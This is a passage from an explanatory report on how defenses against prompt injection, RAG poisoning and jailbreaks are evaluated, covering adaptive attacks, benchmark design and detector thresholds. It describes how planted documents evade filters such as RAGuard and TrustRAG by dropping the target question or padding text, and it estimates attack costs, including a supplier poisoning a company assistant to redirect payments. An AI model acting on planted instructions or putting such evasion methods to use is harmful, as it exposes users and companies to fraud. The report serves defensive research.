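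The adaptive tests used only 40 scenarios for each model, so 7.5% means three successes, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 20%. The researchers deliberately chose scenarios in which the undefended model was vulnerable, which makes the test harder than a random selection would. Across seven older defenses on one model, the worst-case success rate rose on average from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Part of that increase may come from the choice of scenarios, because the static figure came from 420 ordinary scenarios and the adaptive one from the 40 vulnerable ones.

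The attackers may also have been fairly weak. On the undefended model, the adaptive attacks averaged 32.1% success and the fixed ones 33.3%, even though the adaptive attacks were run on the more vulnerable scenarios. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in 96% of scenarios in the study by Nasr and colleagues but averaged only 12.5% here, although on a much smaller model. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense, but the six attacks are general-purpose procedures. An attacker who used that knowledge might target a failure that He and colleagues themselves found, in which the agent correctly says that an instruction is untrusted and then follows it anyway.

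### What a break or a survival proves

A single successful attack refutes the claim that no attacker within a certain threat model can succeed, no matter how many other attacks failed or whether the successful one would work on any other system. Nasr and colleagues could therefore choose their attacks freely for each defense and still refute the claim that it was robust. However, the attack must stay within the threat model, the tested version must match the original defense, and the success must be real rather than a judge's mistake.

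A successful attack by an expert doesn't refute more modest claims, such as that a filter stops most careless attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Survival is much weaker evidence, because a test can fail to find a weakness that exists. Suppose that before the test, a defense has a probability $r$ of being robust, and that the attacker would break a defense that isn't robust with probability $b$. If the defense survives, Bayes' rule gives

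$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-b)}.$$

With $r=10\%$ and a weak attacker who would find a weakness 20% of the time, survival raises the probability only to about 12%. With an attacker who would find one 95% of the time, it rises to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the attacker's strength matters more than survival itself. Testers can roughly estimate $b$ by running the same attacker against defenses that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against a new defense is very weak evidence that the new defense is secure.

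*RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, tested its models against an existing attack optimizer. In most configurations, the optimizer never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper could have reported this as an adaptive success rate of zero, but it states that a failed optimization run is no evidence of robustness and rightly limits its claims to static attacks.

Surviving an attack also shows only that a defense can resist that much effort. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, the prompt-sandwiching defense leaked only small fragments of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, then leaked secrets at round 277 after a long period with little sign of progress. In Anthropic figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, the success rate rose more steadily with the number of attempts. An adaptive attack tool succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of coding scenarios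 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

No number of failed attacks can prove that every possible attack will fail, but an argument about the system's design sometimes can. For example, if all email passes through the company's rule against outside addresses and the rule has no errors, no text the supplier plants can get a document emailed to an outside address. Testers would do better to look for a way around the rule than to try thousands of new wordings.

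## How poisoned-document tests and detection thresholds shape results

Most defenses for RAG systems have to guess from the retrieved texts which ones an attacker planted, because no rule separates false documents from true ones in the way that a rule can stop an agent from emailing an outside address. The way testers build the poisoned collection affects both how accurate those guesses look and how often an attack succeeds against a system with no defense.

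### What changes a result before any defense

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 poisoning attacks and 7 defenses under one setup, called RAG Security Bench. By default, their system retrieves five texts per question and answers with GPT-4o-mini, which also acts as the judge. PoisonArena, the benchmark in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sets up to seven attacks against each other on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers. Even with no defense in place, success rates in these tests moved by tens of percentage points:

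| What the testers changed | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct texts added per question: none, 5, 30 | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62%, 11%, 3% |
| Texts retrieved per question: 5, 10 | PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84%, 54% |
| Model that wrote the poison: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 | PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62%, 84% |
| Similarity score: cosine, dot product | Phantom | 0%, 97% |
| Attackers per question: one, two to seven | PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84%, 12% |

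In the original collection, most questions retrieved only one text that supported the correct answer, which left the attacker four places to fill. Adding five correct texts for each of 100 questions created competition for those places, which explains the result in the first row. Collection size does not explain it, because the additions only increased the collection from 2,681,468 texts to 2,681,968.

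Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching a collection in this way as a simple layer of defense. Their test favored the defender because they knew which questions the attacker would target and put each question in front of the added texts, the same method PoisonedRAG uses to get its texts retrieved. A company could do this for a few critical facts, such as its suppliers' bank details, but hardly for everything staff might ask. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that makes each planted text persuasive on its own, still succeeded for 50% of questions with five added texts and 20% with thirty.

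The number of planted texts matters too. Dahal and Xiong's undefended system gave the target answer to 60 of 100 questions with one planted passage and to 96 with five. Five planted texts can fill the context when the system retrieves five texts, but they can make up at most half of the texts when it retrieves ten. In PoisonArena, retrieving ten texts instead of five reversed a ranking. White-box PoisonedRAG fell from 84% to 54%, while the black-box version fell from 74% to 67%. But Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection worked about as well however many texts the system retrieved. The two benchmarks use different models and similarity scores, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

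The attack code and target system are the same throughout the third row, and only the model that wrote the false passages changes. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a convincing passage within the allowed number of tries. Zhang and colleagues still used it for the main benchmark, partly to save money, so their 62% was measured with a model that is fairly weak at writing these passages.

Phantom plants a text that makes the system refuse any question containing a trigger word. Its result depends on how the retriever compares vectors. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors, while cosine similarity divides that length out. An attacker who can optimize a text against the retriever can therefore raise its dot product by making its vector longer, which has no effect on cosine similarity. Someone who tested only with cosine similarity would have concluded that the attack was ineffective,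 even though it almost always works on systems that use the dot product.

### Several attackers at once

In PoisonArena's contests, each attacker plants five texts supporting a different wrong answer to the same question, but the system still retrieves only five texts in total. Most attackers fail because few of their texts are retrieved. Black-box PoisonedRAG's F1 score for retrieval fell from 0.97 to 0.10. This score combines the share of retrieved texts that are the attacker's with the share of the attacker's texts that are retrieved. The system still retrieved nearly all the texts from GASLITE, an attack that optimizes its texts to rank high, and GASLITE's success rate fell only from 87% to 58%.

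Competition between attacks can also reverse their ranking. When each was used alone, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 74% of questions and an attack called AdvDecoding for 49%. When the two competed, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 34% and AdvDecoding for 39%.

The drop is partly arithmetic, because four attackers who want four different answers can't average more than a 25% success rate unless some replies name several of those answers. PoisonArena counts such a reply as a success for each attacker whose answer it names. The drop doesn't mean that users are safer. In the contest between PoisonedRAG and AdvDecoding, the system gave at least one of the two wrong answers to somewhere between 39% and 73% of questions.

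PoisonArena summarizes the contests with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attack $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}.$$

GASLITE's strength is 1.69 and AdvDecoding's is −0.14, so AdvDecoding should win about 14% of their contests, but in direct contests it succeeded for only 0.15% of questions. The simulation stops when the ranking of the attacks settles, which may be before the strengths settle, so the ranking is more reliable than the strength values.

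Whether competition between attackers matters depends on the system. Rival sellers or political groups may well try to influence the same answer from a web search assistant. The supplier attacking the company assistant is probably the only attacker, so the single-attacker rate is the relevant one.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector typically gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags, and its miss rate is the share of planted documents it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false positives. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use and the two error rates that result.

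AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank documents across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random planted document scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{planted}}>s_{\text{clean}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{planted}}=s_{\text{clean}}).$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every planted document above every clean one gets 1. But a detector with an AUROC of 1 can still be useless if its threshold is badly set. For example, if every clean document scores below 0.3 and every planted one scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 misses all the planted documents.

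Even a low false-positive rate adds up over several documents. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 5% of clean documents and checks the five retrieved for each question. If its errors are independent, the chance that it drops at least one clean document is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

If the errors tend to fall on the same questions, the figure is lower, but it can't be below 5%. How much a dropped document matters depends on what else the system retrieved. The company assistant, for example, might have only one document with the right bank account.

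A filter that scans the whole collection has a different problem. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is planted, and that the filter catches 95% of planted documents and flags 1% of clean ones. It can expect 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones:

$$\frac{0.95\times1}{0.95\times1+0.01\times9{,}999}\approx0.94\%.$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A test on 200 clean documents can't confirm a rate close to that low, because even with no false alarms, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate extends to 1.9%.

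The same filter looks excellent on a typical test set. If five of the ten documents retrieved for a question are planted, 99% of its alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will perform in real use unless the test has a realistic proportion of planted documents. The miss rate and the false-positive rate don't depend directly on that proportion, but they do depend on which documents the testers chose.

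### The question inside the poison

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. This helps the passage rank high, but it also gives detectors an easy clue, because genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested how much published filters depend on clues of this kind. They describe a set of planted texts with two numbers that require no detector:

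- Containment is the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- Length overlap is the share of planted texts whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean documents.

They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. Containment fell from 1 to 0. Every filter saw ten candidate documents per question, drawn from a collection of 24,295, and was tested on 40 questions. The table compares the filters at their operating points:

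| Filter | Misses with the question | Misses without it | False positives, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Looking for the question and nothing else | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% |

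A detector that only looks for the question in each passage caught every original poisoned passage, with fewer false positives than TrustRAG or RAGuard. A near-perfect result on such a test therefore doesn't show that a filter can recognize false content.

RAGuard, by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, lost the most of the published filters. It first retrieves more texts than the system needs, so that clean ones can replace those it removes. It splits each text $R$ into two parts and gives each part a perplexity score, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict:

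$$f(R)=-\frac1{|R|}\sum_i\log p(r_i\mid r_{0:i-1}).$$

RAGuard scores the two parts of a text and flags the text if the difference between the scores falls in the highest or lowest 2.5% of a reference sample. It also flags a text if the higher score or the text's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%. Together, these thresholds allow a false-positive rate of up to about 10%, and Kumar and Sahaym measured an average of 9.8% across four collections.

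Pasting a question in front of a passage probably affects both the similarity and the difference between the parts. Without the question, RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it was much worse at ranking planted passages above clean ones. Even with its threshold adjusted to allow 5% false positives, RAGuard would have missed 79.6% of the planted passages.

Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of RAGuard from its published description. They set its thresholds using clean documents retrieved for other questions, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe using a random sample of the collection, so the original's error rates may differ. For TrustRAG and RAGDefender, Kumar and Sahaym could also run the developers' released code. When all five planted passages were among the ten candidates, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of them if they contained the question and 98.0% if they did not. RAGDefender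 removed 88.4% and 83.0%, respectively. Both defenses look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG's five passages for a question still resemble each other without the question text.

Deleting the question from the planted passages also makes them less likely to be retrieved. In the small collection, 93% of the shortened passages were still retrieved. But when the released code filtered only the top five texts from PoisonedRAG's own retrieval results, the number of planted passages among them fell from 4.79 to 2.40 per question. RAGDefender then removed a smaller share of the planted passages, 59.6% instead of 71.4%, but fewer got through, 0.97 per question instead of 1.37. For TrustRAG, the number that got through rose from 0.05 to 0.36 per question. With the question included, TrustRAG left the model no documents for 84 of the 100 questions.

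### What published evaluations include

Kumar and Sahaym also checked 21 published evaluations of poisoning defenses. They confirmed that eight used planted texts containing the target question and that five others used planted texts that differed from clean ones in length or repetition. In two, the planted texts had neither clue, and they couldn't tell from the published material on the other six. In one evaluation, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the planted ones ran from 119 to 162, so detecting planted passages by word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999.

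Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense used, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. A miss rate is almost meaningless without a false-positive rate, because a filter that removed every document would have a miss rate of zero.

RAG Security Bench is one of the evaluations whose poisoned documents contain the target question, but it does report false-positive rates. It tested two simple detectors, one based on a text's perplexity and the other on the norm of its embedding. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 60% and 61% against these detectors, compared with 62% without a defense. TrustRAG reduced it to 5%, but in the logs, its first stage often removed every retrieved text even when none were poisoned. The model then had to answer from what it learned in training, which can work for well-known facts but not for a company's bank details.

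### Padding the poison

Length was the more important clue in Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, where the planted texts were all shorter than the normal range. They padded these texts to ordinary lengths while keeping the question and the false claim. Sentences from clean documents are an obvious choice of padding, but they add normal content as well as length. As a control, the researchers therefore also used the same sentences with their words shuffled. These are the miss rates:

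| Filter | No padding | Clean sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer | 0.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| RAGuard | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity threshold | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0.0% |

The control changed the conclusion for two of the four filters, RAGuard and the perplexity filter. Clean sentences hid the planted texts from both by making them read more naturally, while shuffled words made them stand out again. An earlier draft of the paper had led with the claim that length caused the perplexity filter to collapse, but the authors withdrew it.

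Their own scorer failed with both kinds of padding. With shuffled words, it missed 98.6% of the planted texts, while RAGuard missed 19.1% on the original Natural Questions passages, although both had an AUROC of 0.953. An AUROC of 0.953 therefore doesn't show whether a filter will catch most planted texts.

The scorer's threshold had become far too strict. It flagged almost no clean documents, and a threshold that allowed 5% false positives would have reduced its miss rate to 32.1%. An operator can set such a threshold from clean documents alone, so part of this failure comes from how the researchers chose the threshold. A different type of model trained on the same features missed none of the padded texts. The experiment shows that a detector can fail despite a good AUROC, but it doesn't show that detectors generally fail this way.

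When the researchers removed both the length difference and the question, the scorer's AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing, so no threshold could help. But only 18% of the modified texts were still retrieved, so the attack had mostly failed too.

Which clue matters depends on the collection. In the financial collection, removing the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 42 percentage points, and padding raised it by about one. In the medical collection, the effects were one point for removing the question and 98 points for padding. Testing only one of these changes would have been misleading about one of the collections.

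Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that they used one retriever, 40 test questions per collection and at most 34,000 documents in each, compared with millions in many other studies. For every collection except Natural Questions, they wrote the PoisonedRAG passages themselves from the published template. Their two numbers predicted fairly well which collections would give near-perfect results, but got the direction wrong in 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and filter. They also found a serious mistake in their version of DRS, another detector. It blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents in an earlier draft and 3.5% after they corrected it. Similar mistakes could remain in the other filters they rebuilt. The results for RAGuard are therefore good evidence that its score depends on the question, but weaker evidence of its exact miss rate.

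### Adaptive tests of RAG filters

An attacker can delete the question without access to the filter or feedback from it. The attack is still adaptive if the attacker deletes the question because the filter responds to it. Developers of RAG filters have tested several such changes, which differ in what the attacker knows and alters.

Cheng and colleagues designed two attacks to evade RAGuard and report that it withstood both. Their attacker knows the retriever's parameters but can't read the collection or query the language model. This is more evidence from adaptive attacks than many defense papers offer. Kumar and Sahaym's survey notes that the RAGuard evaluation paraphrased the question in poisoned passages but never removed it. A paraphrased question keeps its meaning, so the passage should stay close to what the user asks, and that closeness is one of the things RAGuard checks. The reported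 results therefore don't rule out a large loss of protection when the question is removed.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a proof that answers stay accurate if few planted texts survive the filters. The proof multiplies the miss rates of the three checks, which is valid only if their misses are independent. If each check misses half of the planted texts, multiplying gives a survival rate of 12.5%, but if all three miss the same half, 50% survive. A single edit that weakens two of the signals would make such overlap more likely.

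For RAGDefender, the survey lists three sources of poison: PoisonedRAG, passages GPT-4 wrote for the developers, and GARAG, which makes small changes to existing documents. The survey found no test with the question removed. Using different kinds of poison helps show that a filter doesn't depend on one writer's style. It tests adaptation only if the writer knows that RAGDefender groups similar passages and tries to make the planted ones look unrelated.

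TriShieldRAG combines checks on incoming documents with source ratings and agreement among model answers. Its developers did remove the question from the planted text in an adaptive test on the full Natural Questions collection. This attack changes only the planted text and requires knowing only that the filter relies on the question. Kumar and Sahaym report that the filter collapsed, whereas TrustRAG was reported to withstand a similar test. Neither test reported false positives, and each changed only one clue. TrustRAG's released attack code also omits the question-free version described in its paper.

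Kumar and Sahaym went further with an attacker who learns from feedback. It disguised each planted text as an ordinary passage and then replaced words, using up to 500 queries per document to find out whether their own scorer let it through. The scorer's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and for this reason they don't propose it as a defense. They then gave the same texts to the other filters without further changes:

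| Filter | Misses before → after | False positives before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 16.2% → 89.7% | 11.9% → 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% → 36.8% | 4.0% → 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% → 6.9% | 19.8% → 48.7% |

The attack on these three filters was static, meaning nobody revised it against them. An attacker who tuned the poisoned texts to each filter should do at least as well. TrustRAG caught most of the static attack's texts, but it also flagged nearly half of the clean documents.

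Attacks not designed against TrustRAG can also get past it. In PoisonArena, TrustRAG reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 74% to 5%, but reduced GASLITE's only from 87% to 80%. In RAG Security Bench, which didn't include GASLITE, TrustRAG kept the success rate of every targeted attack on Natural Questions to 6% or less.

An attacker may find it even easier to change the number of planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym point out that five similar passages per question are as much a feature of PoisonedRAG as the question itself, and that deleting the question from them leaves this clue in place. The company's supplier can add only one document, so TrustRAG and RAGDefender would have no group of planted texts to find.

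## What an attack costs the attacker

Planted documents are only one of the things an attacker can run out of, and papers measure the rest in units that don't convert neatly into each other:

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Tries at one scenario | The work of preparing each try |
| Queries | Calls to a model or system | The size of the model and the length of the text |
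| Tokens | The pieces of words that models read and write | Price differences between models |
| FLOPs | Floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps | Human work, waiting time and market prices |
| Money | What the attacker pays | The amount of work, because prices change |
| Elapsed time | Hours or days from start to finish | How many machines or people worked at once |
| Human hours | Time that people spend | Their skill |
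| Planted documents | Texts added to the collection | How hard each one was to place |

Human effort is the hardest part of an attack to price. The prize money in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena comes to $4.63 per successful attack, but that doesn't reflect the hours participants put in.

The number of queries an attack uses depends on what counts as a query. GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a string to append to a request, normally tries 512 candidate strings at each of its 500 steps. Nasr and colleagues count every candidate as a query, which makes 256,000 queries for a 20-token string. Counting only the replies that a judge reads would give one query.

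### Equal queries, unequal computation

Researchers usually estimate a model's computation from its size and the length of the text. A model with $N$ parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so processing $L$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

FLOPs. Working backward through the model to calculate gradients takes about twice as much again.

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) break down the compute needed to attack Llama 3.1 8B. Generating a 256-token reply took $3.8\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, while one GCG step took $3.3\times10^{14}$, nearly 90 times as much. Processing the prompt took another $3.2\times10^{12}$, but this is needed only once per prompt. An attacker could therefore draw 100 replies to one prompt for little more compute than one extra GCG step.

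Most published attacks that optimize a prompt don't give up optimization steps to sample more replies. A 250-step GCG run samples one reply at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of the computation. Beyer and colleagues shifted some of the computation in several existing attacks from optimizing prompts to sampling replies, leaving the attacks otherwise unchanged. In the best cases, this matched the original success rate with a hundredth of the computation, or raised it by 37 percentage points with the same computation. Of the five attacks they tested, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts as the search went on.

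To see whether judge errors explained the gain, two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They confirmed 59% of those from single-reply tests and 54% of the most doubtful ones from repeated sampling. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one reply and from 65% to 62% with fifty. The correction overstates the gain if the judge tends to make the same mistake on similar replies, but the mistakes would have to repeat very often to eliminate the gain. The study tested only four models, all small and open, so the best split between searching and sampling may differ on larger systems.

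### The risk-compute curve

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that testers plot an attack's success rate against the computation it uses. It plots these curves for ten open models and three jailbreak attacks. The attack that uses the least computation wraps each request in one of eight disguise templates, chosen at random. The other two are PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request, and GCG. The researchers gave each attack up to ten queries for each of 200 HarmBench requests and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

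They charge each attempt for the target's reply, the judge's verdict and whatever the attack adds:

$$c = 2N_M L_{\text{reply}} + 2N_J L_{\text{judge}} + c_{\text{extra}}.$$

Here $N_M$ and $N_J$ are the sizes of the target and the judge. The extra compute is zero for templates and $2N_A L_A$ for PAIR, where $N_A$ is the size of the rewriting model and $L_A$ is the length of the text it processes. For GCG it is $131\times 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}$, where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the string being optimized. The 131 is 128 candidates (fewer than GCG's usual 512) plus an allowance of three for the gradient.

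To draw the curve, testers vary the query limit from one to ten attempts per request. At each limit, they plot the share of requests broken against the average computation per request, counting only the attempts made until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit. Suppose each attempt uses 10 units of computation, and the attack breaks two of four requests on the first attempt, breaks another on the third and never breaks the last. With a limit of one, it breaks 50% of requests, using an average of 10 units per request. With a limit of three, it breaks 75%, using an average of $(10+10+30+30)/4=20$ units.

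The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, the average computation at the lowest query limit that breaks half of the requests. These are some of the results, in TFLOPs ($10^{12}$ FLOPs):

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3-SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
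| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The four Tulu3 models are one model at successive stages of training. SFT trains it on example answers, DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and RLVR on tasks whose results a program can check. The model was hardest to break after SFT, and the later stages reduced the effort needed to attack it with templates.

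The attacks on Tulu3-DPO rank differently by success rate than by computation. After ten queries, PAIR had succeeded on 75% of the requests, templates on 67% and GCG on 52%. But templates reached 50% with about half of PAIR's computation and less than a tenth of GCG's. An attacker with a choice would start with templates, so 521 TFLOPs is a poor measure of the computation needed to break this model.

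Safety training on Qwen3-4B increased the effort needed for template attacks and PAIR, but it also raised GCG's success rate after ten queries from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used requests in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. On the safety-trained model, the effort needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm, from cybercrime at the lowest to harassment at the highest.

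"Not reached" means only that ten queries were too few. The paper records these cases as infinite cost, but GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so "more than ten queries" would be more accurate.

The second summary figure, average efficiency, is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. Its printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation:

$$AE=\frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}}\int R\,d\bar C.$$

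Here $R$ is the risk and $\bar C$ is the average computation. The area has units of risk times computation, so dividing it by computation leaves an average risk between 0 and 1. The published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must come from a different calculation. The published value for GCG on Tulu3-DPO is 0.0010, close to 0.5 divided by 521. If the values are roughly risk divided by computation, their inverses give the computation per success, about 1,000 TFLOPs for GCG and 96 for templates.

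### The judge's share of the bill

Ehghaghi and colleagues' judge is an 8-billion-parameter model, and they put its average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By their own formula, one verdict on 2,000 tokens costs

$$2\times(8\times10^9)\times2{,}000=3.2\times10^{13}\text{ FLOPs},$$

or 32 TFLOPs. That is more than many of the totals in the table, including the 8.2 TFLOPs for templates on Qwen2.5 0.5B, although every attempt includes a verdict. For that total to be right, the judge's input can't have averaged more than about 510 tokens.

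One possible explanation is that the stated lengths are in characters. In English, 2,000 characters make about 500 tokens, which would take 8 TFLOPs. The software also cuts each request to 1,000 characters and each reply to 1,500 before passing them to the judge. The GCG figures have a similar problem. One step against an 8-billion-parameter model should take at least 168 TFLOPs at the stated lengths, but the published total for the Tulu3 base model is 59. The ranking of the attacks is probably right, since the gaps between them are large, but the exact totals are doubtful.

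The judge's compute also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. From the 0.5B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute, but not against those that need little. However, the larger model uses about 15 times as much compute to generate a reply of the same length. The total for templates could rise by much less than that only because the judge, which is the same size in both tests, accounts for most of it.

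Suppose the judge uses 8 TFLOPs per verdict and a reply has 250 tokens. Without the judge, the template attack's compute rises from about 0.25 TFLOPs on the small model to 7 on the large one, and GCG's rises from about 12 to 380, so both increase roughly 30-fold. This rough reconstruction suggests that the difference in how much the attacks' compute rises comes mainly from including the judge. The attacks still differ in success rate: after ten queries, GCG's fell from 99% on the small model to 73% on the large one, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

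Much of the increase also comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, rather than from greater resistance to attack. Beyer and colleagues adjust for model size by dividing computation by the number of parameters when they compare models.

The cost of running a judge counts toward the cost of an attack only if the attacker needs the judge to carry it out. An automated attacker may need one to decide when to stop, while a person can just read the reply. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may not pay for the target's computation. For example, a supplier who attacks a company's assistant doesn't pay to run it, and learns that the attack succeeded when the money arrives.

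### The cost of one success

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing jailbreaks, records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for every attack. It counts the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to sample replies to it. GCG uses nearly all its resources on the search, while Best-of-N does very little searching and samples thousands of replies. Only one of the four other toolboxes the paper compares tracks any of this, and it records just the elapsed time of a whole run.

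The distinction matters because an attacker can reuse a search. Let $F$ be the cost of the search, $n$ the number of successes that share it, $c$ the cost of each attempt and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The $n$ successes together cost $F+nc/p$, so each one costs

$$\frac{F}{n}+\frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose the supplier spends $300, mostly in working time, building a copy of the company's assistant and finding a document that misleads it. Preparing the document and a matching invoice then costs $20 per attempt, and one attempt in four succeeds, so the attempts cost $80 per success on average. A single success therefore costs $380 in total. If the same wording works on ten companies with similar assistants, the supplier spends the $300 only once, and the average cost per success falls to $110. With a hundred companies,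 it falls to $83.

A company can make the attack more expensive in two ways, and which one works better depends on how widely attackers share the search:

| | One success | 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $380 | $83 |
| Search costs twice as much | $680 | $86 |
| Each attempt is half as likely to succeed | $460 | $163 |

Making the search harder does a lot against an attacker with a single target but almost nothing once someone has published a working attack.

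The risk of being caught can outweigh all these other costs. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of losing a contract that brings the supplier $10,000 in profit, the expected loss is $200 per attempt. This raises the cost per attempt from $20 to $220, and the cost of a single success to $1,180. Logging who added each document could therefore deter the supplier more than anything that slows down the search, though it would matter much less to a stranger with no contract to lose.

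When success rates differ between scenarios, averaging them before applying the formula understates the number of attempts needed per success. If attempts succeed 90% of the time in one scenario and 10% in another, a success takes an average of 1.1 attempts in the first and 10 in the second. The average across the two is 5.6, but applying the formula to the average success rate of 50% gives only two. If attempts never succeed in one of the scenarios, the average number needed is infinite. Real attackers give up at some point, so testers can set a limit and divide the total resources the attacker used, including on failures, by the number of successes. On a risk-compute curve, this is the average computation divided by the risk.

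Spending more doesn't remove every limit on an attack. If the supplier can add only one document, a larger budget won't let it add a second. But that document may stay in the collection for months, and the supplier gets another chance at no extra cost each time an employee asks about the account.

### What automated attacks cost in dollars

*T-MAP* (2026) reports in full what its attacks on agents required. In its tests, the attacker is the agent's user, and cooperating models write requests, analyze the agent's actions and write better requests. The method searches for one working attack for each of 64 combinations of harm and style, making 64 opening attempts and 300 further ones. It counts an attack as realized if the agent carried out the whole harmful action.

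The attacker's model, DeepSeek-V3.2, cost $0.28 per million tokens read and $0.42 per million written. The target, GPT-5-mini, cost $0.25 and $2.00. Dividing each bill by the number of realized attacks gives the last column:

| Tools the agent could use | Total cost | Realized attacks, out of 64 | Cost per realized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | $4.38 | 41 | $0.11 |
| Running code | $4.21 | 36 | $0.12 |
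| Gmail | $3.90 | 30 | $0.13 |
| Web browser | $3.85 | 24 | $0.16 |
| File system | $13.67 | 54 | $0.25 |

The file system had the highest success rate. It also had the highest cost per attack, because the agent had to read much more text. These costs include the failed attempts and the judge, but not the work of designing the method. They cover only finding an attack, and reusing it would add $c/p$ for each new victim.

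The cost of an attack also depends on what the provider charges for the target model. For the agent that runs code, running the target cost the attacker from $1.47 with GPT-OSS-120B to $20.51 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was priced at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Anthropic could raise this attacker's costs by charging more, without making the model safer. An attacker who plants text in an email for someone else's agent to read would not pay to run the target.

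The search cost can include designing the attack method. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to design complete jailbreaking systems, test them and improve the best ones over several generations. Within six generations, a system developed against Llama-2-7B succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests. The resulting systems also had success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 60% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being tuned for either model. The design cost therefore belongs in $F$, and each new model or request that the system succeeds on increases $n$. Each attempt still has its own cost because the system searches for a prompt for every request.

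### Choosing which attack to try first

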